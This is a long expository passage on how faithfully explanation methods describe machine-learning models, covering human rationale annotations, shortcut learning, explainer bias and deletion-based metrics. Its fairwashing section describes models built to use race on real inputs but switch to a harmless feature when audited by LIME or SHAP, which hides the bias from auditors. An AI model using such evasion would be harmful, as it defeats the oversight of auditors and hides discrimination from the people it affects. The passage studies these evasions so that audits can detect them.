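The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of predictor. Suppose somebody falsely attributes model R's answer to the words "dull" and "wooden", and we test this explanation on 100 other reviews. In 90 of them, either R gives a low rating and the review contains at least one of the two words, or neither is true. In the other ten, only one is true. A predictor who believes the explanation will be right about R on the first 90 and wrong on the last ten. If the predictor's accuracy without the explanation was 0.70, the NSG is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, nearly twice the best result in Mayne and colleagues' study. If wording and rating coincided in all 100 reviews, the false explanation would get the maximum score of 1.

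To expose it, we need a counterfactual that changes one and leaves the other alone.

| Version of the review | Model R | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without "dull" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without "3/10" | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Without "dull" and "wooden" | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Deleting only "dull" doesn't distinguish the models, but deleting the rating or deleting both words does. Karvonen and colleagues run such targeted tests on real conversations. In one test, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This strongly supports the explanation that the names caused the mistake.

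Mayne and colleagues draw their counterfactuals from real data, and AXE also uses real data. This keeps the tests realistic but makes the most informative cases scarce. Few people write a scathing review and give nine out of ten, which is why the rating is such a good shortcut. The false explanation may not harm a user who will only run R on ordinary reviews, but a website that is about to remove ratings from its reviews needs the true one, because without ratings R would give every review a probability of 0.5.

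An explanation can also predict well while leaving something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this point about experiments that plant hints in a language model's prompt. A written explanation may omit the hint and still give an observer enough information to reach the model's answer.

### Equal behaviour, different mechanism

Better counterfactuals would solve the problem with R and W, but models can differ in ways that no test of behaviour would reveal. Imagine a model S that answers 0.95 and stops if it finds "dull", and checks for "wooden" only if it doesn't. Suppose W always checks for both words. The two models still give the same output for every possible review, but S never checks for "wooden" in the review of the dull and wooden film. An explanation that says both words produced the answer is therefore right about W and wrong about S, and we would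 have to look at the program to find out which model we have, because no edit to the text would show it.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation claims. If it only describes how the output depends on the words, W and S have the same explanation, as Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom requires. Karvonen and colleagues limit themselves to explanations of this kind, which they define as testable claims about behaviour, not accounts of the model's internal computation. If an explanation is about what the model did, accurate predictions can support it but can't establish it.

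Philosophers of science know the problem from simulations. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers as a slide rule does, though most people don't multiply that way.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses this distinction in its measurements. It examines when a language model with public internals can stand in for one whose internals are secret, and checks separately whether the two give similar outputs, whether deleting the same parts of the input affects them similarly, and whether their internal mechanisms match. Two models can pass the first check and fail the second, as R and W do on reviews where rating and wording agree. The third check requires access to both models' internals.

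Researchers who do have access face a similar difficulty. They often study a large network through a proxy, another network that rebuilds the original's internal states from simpler features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, warns that a proxy may contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original. Safety researchers might also find no circuit for deception in the proxy and wrongly conclude that the original has none. The review suggests looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two networks can differ internally, given how closely the proxy reproduces the original's internal states.

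## Where annotations and the model's evidence part

Like a proxy network, a human annotation can include evidence the model never used. It can also omit evidence the model did use, sometimes even when people would find that evidence reasonable. In the film review, the annotator marked "dull" but not "wooden". An explanation that cited only "wooden" would get an overlap score of zero, though the annotator would probably find it reasonable, since wooden acting is a good reason to call a review negative.

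Annotators may leave a word unmarked because it seems irrelevant or just unnecessary, but an explanation that cites the word is implausible only if the word seems irrelevant. Low overlap with the annotations can therefore underestimate how convincing an explanation is, as well as how accurately it reflects the evidence the model used.

### Enough evidence or all the evidence

*ERASER* brings together seven datasets with human rationales. It defines a rationale as evidence that is sufficient to support the label, so a rationale can leave out other evidence that also supports it. For three datasets of long documents, hired annotators marked some of the test documents again, this time including all the supporting evidence.

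| Dataset | Task | Exhaustive marking |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | decide whether a review is positive or negative | new marks for the whole test set |
| Evidence Inference | find a treatment's effect in a report of a clinical trial | new marks for a subset |
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question from Wikipedia | new marks for a subset |
| FEVER | check a claim against source texts | more or less, in the original |
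| MultiRC | judge answers to questions about a passage | more or less, in the original |
| CoS-E | answer a common-sense question | more or less, in the original |
| e-SNLI | decide how two sentences are related | more or less, in the original |

The original annotators of the long documents seem to have left out a lot of evidence. In the validation data, they marked 7.45% of the text of film reviews, while the exhaustive annotators marked 19.10%. For trial reports, the figures were 1.38% and 4.47%. The two groups worked on different sets of documents, so some of the gap may have other causes. But the original annotations of trial reports contain about 1.3 passages per question and the exhaustive ones about 5, which suggests that the original annotators often stopped early.

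These omissions lower the scores of correct explanations. Model W based its prediction on "dull" and "wooden", but the explanation that cites both words has an F1 of only 0.67 because the annotation omits "wooden", which most readers would accept as evidence. The incomplete explanation "dull" has an F1 of 1.

The loss could be larger on real reviews, and an explainer could get a mediocre score even if it found all the evidence that people recognise. Suppose the two groups of film reviews in ERASER are alike, and the original annotators would have marked only words that the exhaustive annotators also marked. An explanation that matched the exhaustive marks perfectly would then have a precision of about 0.39 and an F1 of 0.56 against the original marks. Under the same assumptions, its F1 for trial reports would be about 0.47.

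Even annotation that counts as exhaustive may follow a rule that leaves out evidence. In e-SNLI, when the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, annotators are allowed to mark words only in the second. An example is the pair "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a guitar for his family". A model that compares them has to use the first sentence to establish that it doesn't mention a family. An accurate explanation would cite words from both sentences, but the rule makes the words from the first count as errors.

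### Evidence the model did not need

An annotation can also include evidence the model didn't use. This is clear in artificial graphs, where researchers plant the motif that determines the label and so know everything that makes the label correct. Even so, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that existing comparisons with planted motifs were often unfair to explainers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises four pitfalls they identified: predictions made by default, redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak models.

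Two of those researchers later helped build a network that shows the first two pitfalls. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) describe a graph network in which small decision trees make every calculation, so people can read its rules. It was about as accurate as an ordinary graph network on the datasets they tried.

On one dataset, the task is to distinguish graphs that contain a house from graphs that contain a cycle (a ring of nodes). The readable network was always right, but it had learned to recognise only houses. It predicted "house" if it found at least five nodes that belonged to a house, and "cycle" otherwise.

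Suppose a network computes the log-odds of "cycle" as 3 − 6h, where h is 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 if it doesn't. The constant 3 is the bias term. A graph with a cycle and no house has log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 0.95, and the cycle contributes nothing to that prediction. The true explanation is that the network found no house. A heat map can't show this because the graph has no house to shade, yet the annotation marks the whole cycle as the explanation. When Müller and colleagues extracted a heat map from their network for one such graph, only one node of the cycle received high importance.

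Redundant evidence appears in a dataset that attaches six-node cycles to a large tree, where the task is to identify the nodes in a cycle. Every tree node except the root has one link or three, so a node with exactly two links almost certainly belongs to a cycle. The readable network detected nodes whose neighbours had two links. It used only two steps, too few for information to reach a node from the opposite side of its cycle. An explanation that highlighted the whole cycle would match the annotation but include a node that could not have affected the prediction.

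A network can evidently get every answer right while using much less than the annotated evidence, but these examples don't prove that ordinary networks do. Müller and colleagues prune their decision trees, removing any rule that isn't needed for accuracy, so their network may use less of a motif than an unpruned one would.

The ordinary network in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* could usually make the right prediction from the square or the triangle of a house alone. If it used only the triangle, a faithful explanation would contain three of the five annotated nodes, for a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The explanation would lose marks for omitting two nodes that the network didn't use. This differs from the case of W, whose explanation lost marks for including evidence that W used.

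The paper that reported that finding proposes testing several candidate motifs on the trained network and using the one that gives the most confident and accurate predictions as the reference. This is an improvement because it makes the reference depend on the model, but it shows only that a motif is enough for the prediction. If the triangle and the square are both enough, we can't tell from the test which one the network used when both were present, or whether it used both. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns that when several explanations are valid, comparing with only one of them can make a good result look weak.

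The same experiments give a reason not to trim explanations to the size of the official answer. A house has six links, so researchers often keep only the six links that an explainer scores highest. For nodes at the top of a house, doing this with GNNExplainer, a popular explainer, changed the network's prediction in 66% of cases. Either the explainer had picked the wrong links or the network needed more than six.

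Trivial explanations create the opposite problem, since an explainer can score well without describing the network. On the early artificial datasets, the motif is usually right next to the node in question, so a program that always highlights the nearest nodes will often find it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports a later comparison in which simple baselines almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on those datasets. One of these baselines was PageRank, which ranks a graph's nodes by their links and doesn't use the trained network.

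A weak model may not have learned the annotated motif, so an explainer that fails to find the motif may be right. A network's design can also force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif, in which case an accurate explanation cannot consist of the motif alone.

MUTAG is a real dataset of molecules that chemists have labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. Several papers treat a nitro group, NO₂, as the correct explanation, but Müller and colleagues found that every molecule in the dataset contains one, so its presence can't distinguish the two classes. They also classified 89% of the molecules correctly with a simple rule based on how many links the atoms have. Part of the confusion is that several papers used a different dataset, Mutagenicity, and called it MUTAG.

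Faber and colleagues built three artificial datasets to avoid the pitfalls, and no explainer did well on all three. Later researchers followed their advice but still disagreed about which explainer was best. In one comparison, SubgraphX came first on artificial graphs designed to avoid the pitfalls, while gradient methods came first on three real datasets modified so that each prediction had a unique explanation. Removing the known faults from the reference may make a comparison fairer, but the best explainer on one dataset may not be the best on another.

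### Answering without the question

Text models can also be accurate without the evidence a person would use. When Ju and colleagues deleted the questions from a reading-comprehension test, their network still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. Since it had originally answered 65.7% correctly, it must have gotten at least about 45% right without the questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

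One of their examples suggests how this is possible. The question asks about the author's attitude to industry awards for quieter equipment, and the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". The passage says that many people "optimistically" expected the awards to encourage quieter appliances. The options show that the question is about an attitude, so even a person could make a reasonable guess without seeing the question. Some of the 64.0% may therefore reflect how easy the questions were to infer rather than a peculiar way of reasoning.

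The result raises a concern about the practice of comparing explanations with annotations only when the model is right. In this experiment, that restriction would favor cases where the network did not need the question, which people would consider essential evidence.

### Workers and instructions

So far, we have taken the annotation as fixed. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how much it depends on who marks the words and what they are told to do. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, to annotate 100 texts from CoS-E and 100 from SST-2, a dataset of short extracts from film reviews. Three people annotated each text.

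The site records what share of a worker's past tasks employers approved. When Chiang and Lee accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although they had warned in the instructions that they would reject such work. With a minimum of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But bad annotations appeared at every approval level. Some workers marked only the first word of each text, and others seemed to choose at random. The site's "master" qualification didn't exclude all such workers, so Chiang and Lee ran a trial and picked reliable workers by hand.

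These workers then received seven sets of instructions. Some asked for words that "support" the sentiment, and others for words or parts "critical for predicting" it. Two included examples with either a few key words or complete phrases highlighted. The most precise set told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the sentiment.

Chiang and Lee also trained a BERT network on SST-2 and compared the outputs of several explainers with each set of annotations. The table gives results for three of the instructions and two of the explainers. One explainer uses the gradient for each word, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. Agreement is Cohen's kappa between the explainer and the closest of the three annotators, averaged over the texts.

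| Instruction | Share of words marked | Agreement, gradient | Agreement, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Follow examples that highlight complete phrases | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Every row used the same network and the same explainer scores for each word. Only the annotations changed, along with the number of top-scoring words that Chiang and Lee kept to match the annotations' length. Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient under one instruction and worse under the other two. With only 100 texts, some of this may be chance, but a measure of fidelity should not depend on how the instructions to annotators were worded.

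On CoS-E, people agreed much more than on SST-2, and most of the SST-2 patterns did not appear. Chiang and Lee suggest that the shorter texts leave less room for disagreement, and that common sense varies less between people than opinions about films. Even on CoS-E, the share of words marked ranged from 0.20 to 0.43. The explainers' results also differed, possibly because of the weak-model pitfall, since the CoS-E network was right only 48.5% of the time.

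The precise instruction produced the best agreement between annotators on SST-2, but it can fail when evidence is redundant. Suppose we ask an annotator whether removing "dull" from our review would reduce their confidence that it is negative. The answer may be no, because "wooden" and "3/10" are still there, and it may be no for each of those too. An annotator who followed the instruction literally could then mark nothing, even though the review contains three pieces of evidence. Tests that remove one word at a time from a model's input fail for the same reason.

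Published datasets often lack the details needed to judge these effects. Chiang and Lee point out that ERASER's creators described the workers but not the detailed instructions for the three datasets they re-annotated. For the other four, the original papers gave the instructions but little information about the workers.

Even careful people disagree when asked to mark all the evidence in a text. Two fluent English speakers exhaustively annotated ERASER's film reviews, after comparing their work on six reviews with the researchers' own annotations. ERASER reports how well each annotator agreed with the majority, and the average kappa was 0.71. This measure inflates agreement, because each person's marks help determine the majority. With two annotators, a majority presumably means both. If so, the reported precision of 0.69 means that about 31% of the words one person marked were words the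 other did not mark.

### What exhaustive annotation would fix

If the annotator of our film review had marked both "dull" and "wooden", the true explanation of W would have scored 1. But someone who marks all the evidence for "negative" should arguably mark "3/10" too, since a low rating is a strong sign that a review is negative. The table shows the F1 of four explanations against the original annotation and against one that includes all three.

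| Explanation | True of | F1, only "dull" marked | F1, all three marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "wooden" | W | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "3/10" | R | 0 | 0.50 |
| "dull" | neither, though partly right for W | 1 | 0.50 |
| "dull", "wooden", "3/10" | neither | 0.50 | 1 |

Exhaustive marking raises the precision of both true explanations to 1, because each cites only marked evidence. Precision also becomes more informative about the model. If we trust an explainer on other grounds, and it highlights a word that exhaustive annotators left unmarked, the model probably relied on something that isn't a good reason for the label. With ordinary annotation, we couldn't rule out that the annotator had stopped early.

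Even with exhaustive annotation, recall doesn't measure whether an explanation includes all the evidence a model used. ERASER says that such annotation lets recall measure directly how complete an explanation is, which is correct if a complete explanation is one that includes all the evidence for the label. But neither model used all of that evidence, so the only explanation with perfect recall is false of both. The true explanation of R gets the same recall as the incomplete explanation "dull". A model can use one good piece of evidence and ignore the rest, and better annotation can't show which one it used.

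Exhaustive annotation also can't identify the evidence for a prediction that a network makes by default. People could mark every node of a cycle and agree perfectly, but the network would still have predicted "cycle" because it detected no house.

A complete list of the evidence the model used would handle all these cases. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) show what such a list could look like for a small graph network they wrote themselves, which labels each node by a majority vote among its neighbours. They call a set of links important if removing the whole set lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, but removing only part of it does not. Their reference list contains every link in at least one important set.

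This definition gives the right answer for both models when we apply it to words instead of links. R's only important set is the rating, so its reference is "3/10" alone. W's only important set is the pair of adjectives, so its reference contains both. When the network predicts a class by default, no removal changes the answer, so the class has no important sets and its reference is correctly empty.

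Nerini and colleagues knew the network's rules, so they could prove which links mattered. They tested five explainers against this reference, and none could always identify the important links. For a trained network whose rules we don't know, we would have to search for important sets of inputs by trial and error, and even a 100-word review has about 10³⁰ possible sets of words to remove.

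## Bias in the model, the annotators and the explanation method

Some of the gaps between annotation and a model's evidence are systematic, and people use the word "bias" for several of their causes. A model is biased if it relies on a shortcut or on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race by which the law forbids people to discriminate. Annotators are biased if what they mark depends on who they are. An explainer is biased if it favors certain words, positions or parts of a picture whether or not the model used them. (A network's bias terms are unrelated.)

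Only bias in the explanation method lowers fidelity. An explanation of a biased model can be perfectly accurate, and biased annotators affect an explanation's score but not the explanation itself.

### Shortcuts that an accurate explanation must report

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heat maps for two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind called a Fisher vector classifier. Both did well on test pictures of horses, cars and other objects. For some horse pictures, the network's heat map covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on the bottom left corner, where a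 tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

An annotator would have marked the horse, so the heat map on the tag would have scored badly for overlap with the annotation, even though it correctly showed the evidence the Fisher vector classifier used. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

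The network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heat maps themselves, but found it using a program that grouped similar heat maps together.

Medical images contain many shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that tubes and pacemakers are often easier for a model to detect than a disease, and can affect its predictions more. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain on an X-ray suggests that the collapse has already been diagnosed. A model that relies on drains may do well in tests but miss untreated patients. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on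 those without.

In their own study, Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 probes at different depths and trained them to detect collapsed lungs. The final probe's AUROC was 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without, a much smaller gap. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the later probes were more confident if there was a drain, which Pedersen and colleagues take as a sign of the shortcut. This is fairly weak evidence because they measured confidence as distance from 0.5, which doesn't show whether the drains made a collapsed lung seem more likely. The drain labels were also unreliable, as three of the five X-rays they inspected by eye had an unlabelled drain.

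A model can also contain information about a shortcut without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on UNI, a model for images of tissue. A classifier using UNI's internal features could identify the hospital an image came from with an AUROC of 0.948. Removing this information from the features lowered that AUROC to 0.579, but lowered the AUROC for identifying disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease classifier therefore relied little on information about the hospital. In a test of 20 such models, however, those with greater access to technical cues tended to make more errors when the researchers had made hospital and diagnosis correlate.

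Even the most thorough annotators would miss some shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible ones, such as surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin, but adds that networks can exploit cues that are not obvious to people.

### A bias planted to test explainers

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, deliberately trained a biased network to test whether explainers would reveal the bias. Each graph in their MixMotif dataset has a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) and an attached motif (a cycle, house or grid), and the task is to name the motif. In the unbiased version, every motif is equally common on every base. In the biased version, 80% of cycles are on trees, 80% of houses are on ladders, and 80% of grids are on wheels.

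They explained both networks with PGExplainer and a modified version of it. PGExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the network's prediction. The modified version also requires the network's internal states for that part to resemble those for the whole graph. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the motif's links from the rest.

| | Network trained on unbiased graphs | Network trained on biased graphs |
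|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased graphs | 98.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on biased graphs | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| AUROC for the motif, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| AUROC for the motif, modified version | 0.795 | 0.266 |

The second network's accuracy fell sharply when the base no longer indicated the motif, so it relied on the base. PGExplainer highlighted the motif as much as before. A likely reason is that the motif alone was often enough to preserve the prediction, even if the network also used the base. The modified version gave very different explanations of the two networks, which would have alerted a researcher to the bias.

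Zhao and colleagues treat a lower AUROC as better for the biased network, but the score of 0.266 may exaggerate the bias. A network that used only the base could classify at most 80% of the biased graphs correctly. This network classified 99.4% correctly, so it must have used the motifs as well.

### Annotators who mark different evidence

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether agreement between models and people depends on which people we ask. They recruited 744 annotators in six groups, combining two age ranges (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). The texts came from CoS-E, SST-2 and DynaSent (a set of customer reviews). Each person labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported their labels. Every text had one annotation from each group.

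The groups marked different words even when all six chose the same label. The F1 between pairs of groups was 0.60 to 0.67 on DynaSent, 0.52 to 0.64 on SST-2 and 0.41 to 0.52 on CoS-E. On average, White annotators' marks were the most similar to other groups' marks, and young Black annotators' were the least similar.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the annotations with explanations of 16 language models. On the two sentiment datasets, the explanations usually agreed more with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators of SST-2. There were no large group differences on CoS-E. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the average F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the groups a model agreed with most and least averaged 0.054. Some of this gap may reflect how much each group marked, because the researchers matched the length of the explanations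 to each group's average annotation length.

The gap can't be a difference in fidelity, since the models and the explainer were the same for every group. Researchers who chose an explainer by its agreement with one group would be selecting for that group's marking habits. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude instead that models may be less robust for groups whose rationales differ from the models' explanations. That follows only if the explanations accurately describe the models, which the study didn't test because it measured plausibility rather than fidelity.

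The study also weakens the argument that accurate models tend to use the evidence people use. Larger models were generally more accurate, but in most comparisons their explanations agreed less with people. Either the larger models relied less on the evidence people use, or the explainers described them less well.

### Explainers with preferences of their own

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested what explainers favor when the data contain no real pattern. They trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with labels chosen at random. As expected, the networks did no better than chance on new examples.

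They then recorded which token each of six explainers ranked highest in 1,000 test examples. Without any bias, the top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token. The table shows how far four of the explainers were from an even spread, where 0 is even and 1 is the maximum distance. The position results are for sequences of full stops and commas, and the token results are for shuffled sets of punctuation marks.

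| Explainer | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The plain gradient had the strongest biases here, and on ModernBERT its explanations were strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Across all the artificial datasets, ModernBERT's explanations tended to have less position bias than BERT's but more bias towards particular tokens.

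Random labels don't guarantee that a network treats all positions alike. It could have learned by accident to react to the first token, and an explanation that highlighted that token would then be accurate. Kamp and colleagues accept that the model contributes to the bias, but argue that some of it must come from the explainers, because different explainers favored different positions on the same networks.

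The problem did not show up in the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which were close to zero on the punctuation sets for every explainer, including the gradient. The networks had learned nothing useful, so removing tokens barely changed their outputs.

The preferences were weaker when the networks had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to detect statements about causes, using three-sentence texts in all six possible orders. Both models had an F1 above 0.98. Explanations of BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT's positive examples, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

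Explanation methods tend to highlight conspicuous areas of an image. *Feature salience* put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. One set of networks was trained on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, another on data where half of each had it, and a third on pictures without it. Only the first set could use the watermark as a shortcut. Those networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar data, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

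Five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three sets of networks. Whether a picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or irrelevant in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. The heat maps in the Clever Hans study are somewhat more trustworthy, because the same method gave a different result for the neural network on the same pictures, but cutting and pasting the tag provided the conclusive evidence of the shortcut.

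The watermark maps were less clearly unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 when most of the dog pictures and few of the cat pictures had a watermark. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so a map that highlighted it may have been partly faithful.

Stronger evidence of a biased explainer came from reversing the code for brightness, so that 1 meant black instead of white. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on the new code were about as accurate. Yet three of the five explainers now generally gave the area less importance when the watermark was present. A possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies by a pixel's distance from a baseline, usually 0, so a pixel with the value 0 gets no importance even if the network relies on it.

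### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting an explanation that hides a protected attribute the model used. The simplest way to do this is to edit the explanation. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) describe setting the importance of words related to sex or race to zero and leaving the other values unchanged. In an experiment with 200 people, they found that deceptive explanations could fool readers.

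They also prove that such omissions are sometimes detectable. Suppose two job applications are identical except that one contains "he" and the other "she", the model accepts only one of them, and both explanations give the pronoun no importance. At least one explanation must be false, because only the pronoun could have changed the decision. But an auditor's records may not contain such a pair. Checking whether the explanation supports the decision won't reliably expose the omission either. As Schneider and colleagues point out, a candidate's qualifications may be enough to justify the decision even if sex also influenced it.

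A more elaborate method is to build a model that causes an unaltered explanation method to give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that uses race on real cases but switches to a harmless feature, called a foil, when an input looks artificial. Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack with one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. In ten comparisons, they checked whether a metric gave higher scores to explanations that named the protected attribute than to those that named a foil.

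| Metric | What it measures | Failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | how well the cited feature predicts the model's outputs on real data | 0 |
| PGI | how much the output changes when the cited feature changes | 3 |
| PGU | how little the output changes when the other features change | 7 |

AXE scored the accurate explanations between 0.955 and 1, and the false ones between 0.68 and 0.765. PGI and PGU alter the inputs, which can make the model switch to its unbiased behaviour. In one lending test, changing the foil moved the output by 0.148 on average, while changing the protected attribute moved it by 0.032, so PGI rated the false explanation higher.

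This was a favorable test for AXE. On real data the models used only the protected attribute, so no other feature could predict their outputs better. An unused stand-in for sex, such as the applicant's title, would probably score almost as well, like the credit score in the earlier lending example. The auditor also has to think of testing the protected attribute and have it on record, because a score of 0.74 doesn't look suspicious until another feature scores 0.99.

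Scoring explanations by plausibility, or how well they match an annotator's reasons, can reward them for hiding a model's bias. Someone asked to mark good reasons for refusing a loan is unlikely to mark the applicant's sex. Suppose the annotator marks income and debts, but the model used income and sex. An explanation that correctly cites income and sex has an F1 of 0.5, and deleting "sex" raises it to 0.67. In general, F1 = 2m/(e + a), where e is the number of features the explanation cites, a is the number the annotator marked, and m is the number in both lists. Deleting a cited feature that the annotator didn't mark reduces only e, so it raises the score whenever m is above zero.

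An explanation can hide a model's bias without any dishonesty. Judged by agreement with the motifs, PGExplainer's explanations of the biased MixMotif network would score 0.748, against 0.266 for the modified version's, although they gave no sign of the bias. A faithful explanation that includes sex doesn't prove discrimination, since the model may use sex only as a suppressor, but leaving it out gives people no reason to check.

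### What a mismatch allows us to infer

When a heat map doesn't match an expert's outline of a tumour, the cause may be a badly behaved model, the annotator or the explanation method. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, consider the first case interesting in itself.

Suppose a model used either the wording or the rating in the film review, and the annotation and the explanation each name one of these. If they name different ones, exactly one matches what the model used, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they name the same one, either both match or neither does. To find out, we need separate evidence about the model, such as how its output changes when we delete the rating.

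| Annotator marked | Explanation cites | Model used | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wording | rating | rating | Mismatch. If we know the model used the rating, the explanation is accurate and the model has a shortcut. |
| wording | rating | wording | Mismatch. If we know the model used the wording, the explainer is at fault. |
| rating | wording | wording | Mismatch. If we know the model used the wording, the explanation is accurate and the annotator relied on something else. |
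| rating | wording | rating | Mismatch. If we know the model used the rating, the explanation hides it. |
| wording | wording | wording | No mismatch. The explanation is accurate, but the agreement doesn't prove it. |
| wording | wording | rating | No mismatch. The explanation hides a shortcut, and the agreement makes it look accurate. |
| rating | rating | rating | No mismatch. The explanation is accurate, but the agreement gives no warning of the shortcut. |
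| rating | rating | wording | No mismatch. The annotator and the explainer both picked something the model ignored. |

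## Testing fidelity without human judgement

If tests that alter the input and rerun the model are reliable, researchers can judge explanations against the model alone in practice as well as in principle.

### Removing the evidence and keeping it

*ERASER* gives formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion scores introduced earlier. Let x be the input, r the words that the explanation cites, and m(x) the probability the model gives to the label it predicted for x. Then

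comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

| Model | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | "3/10" | 0.45 | 0 |
| R | "dull" | 0 | 0.45 |
| W | "dull" | 0 | 0 |
| W | "dull", "wooden" | 0.45 | 0 |

For R, the true explanation does better on both scores, although it had the lowest possible overlap with the annotation. For W, citing just "dull" does well only on sufficiency, while citing both adjectives gives the best result on both scores.

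We need both scores to reach these conclusions. On W, only a sufficiency of 0.45 distinguishes an irrelevant word such as "plot" from "dull". But sufficiency alone can't distinguish "dull" from the complete explanation.

Even together, the scores don't penalise padding. An explanation that cites every word in the review gets 0.45 and 0 for both models. *ERASER* therefore fixes the number of words an explainer may cite, using the average number that annotators marked in each dataset. The test then relies on human judgement, but only to set the length of the explanation. The benchmark also averages the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

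An explainer's results on these tests can differ sharply from its agreement with human annotation. *ERASER* reports that, on the common-sense questions in CoS-E, attention weights matched the annotators' marks best of the three explainers tested, but their comprehensiveness was 0.080, hardly better than the 0.072 for random scores. LIME matched the marks less well than random scores did, but had by far the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.223.

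Image researchers often use curves instead. They plot the model's output as they delete pixels in order of importance, then plot it again as they add the pixels to an empty picture in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It repeats the test with two ways of altering pixels, because earlier work had shown that such choices can affect the result. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that comparing explainers can be unfair if their scores cause different amounts of information to be lost, and it adjusts for the expected loss.

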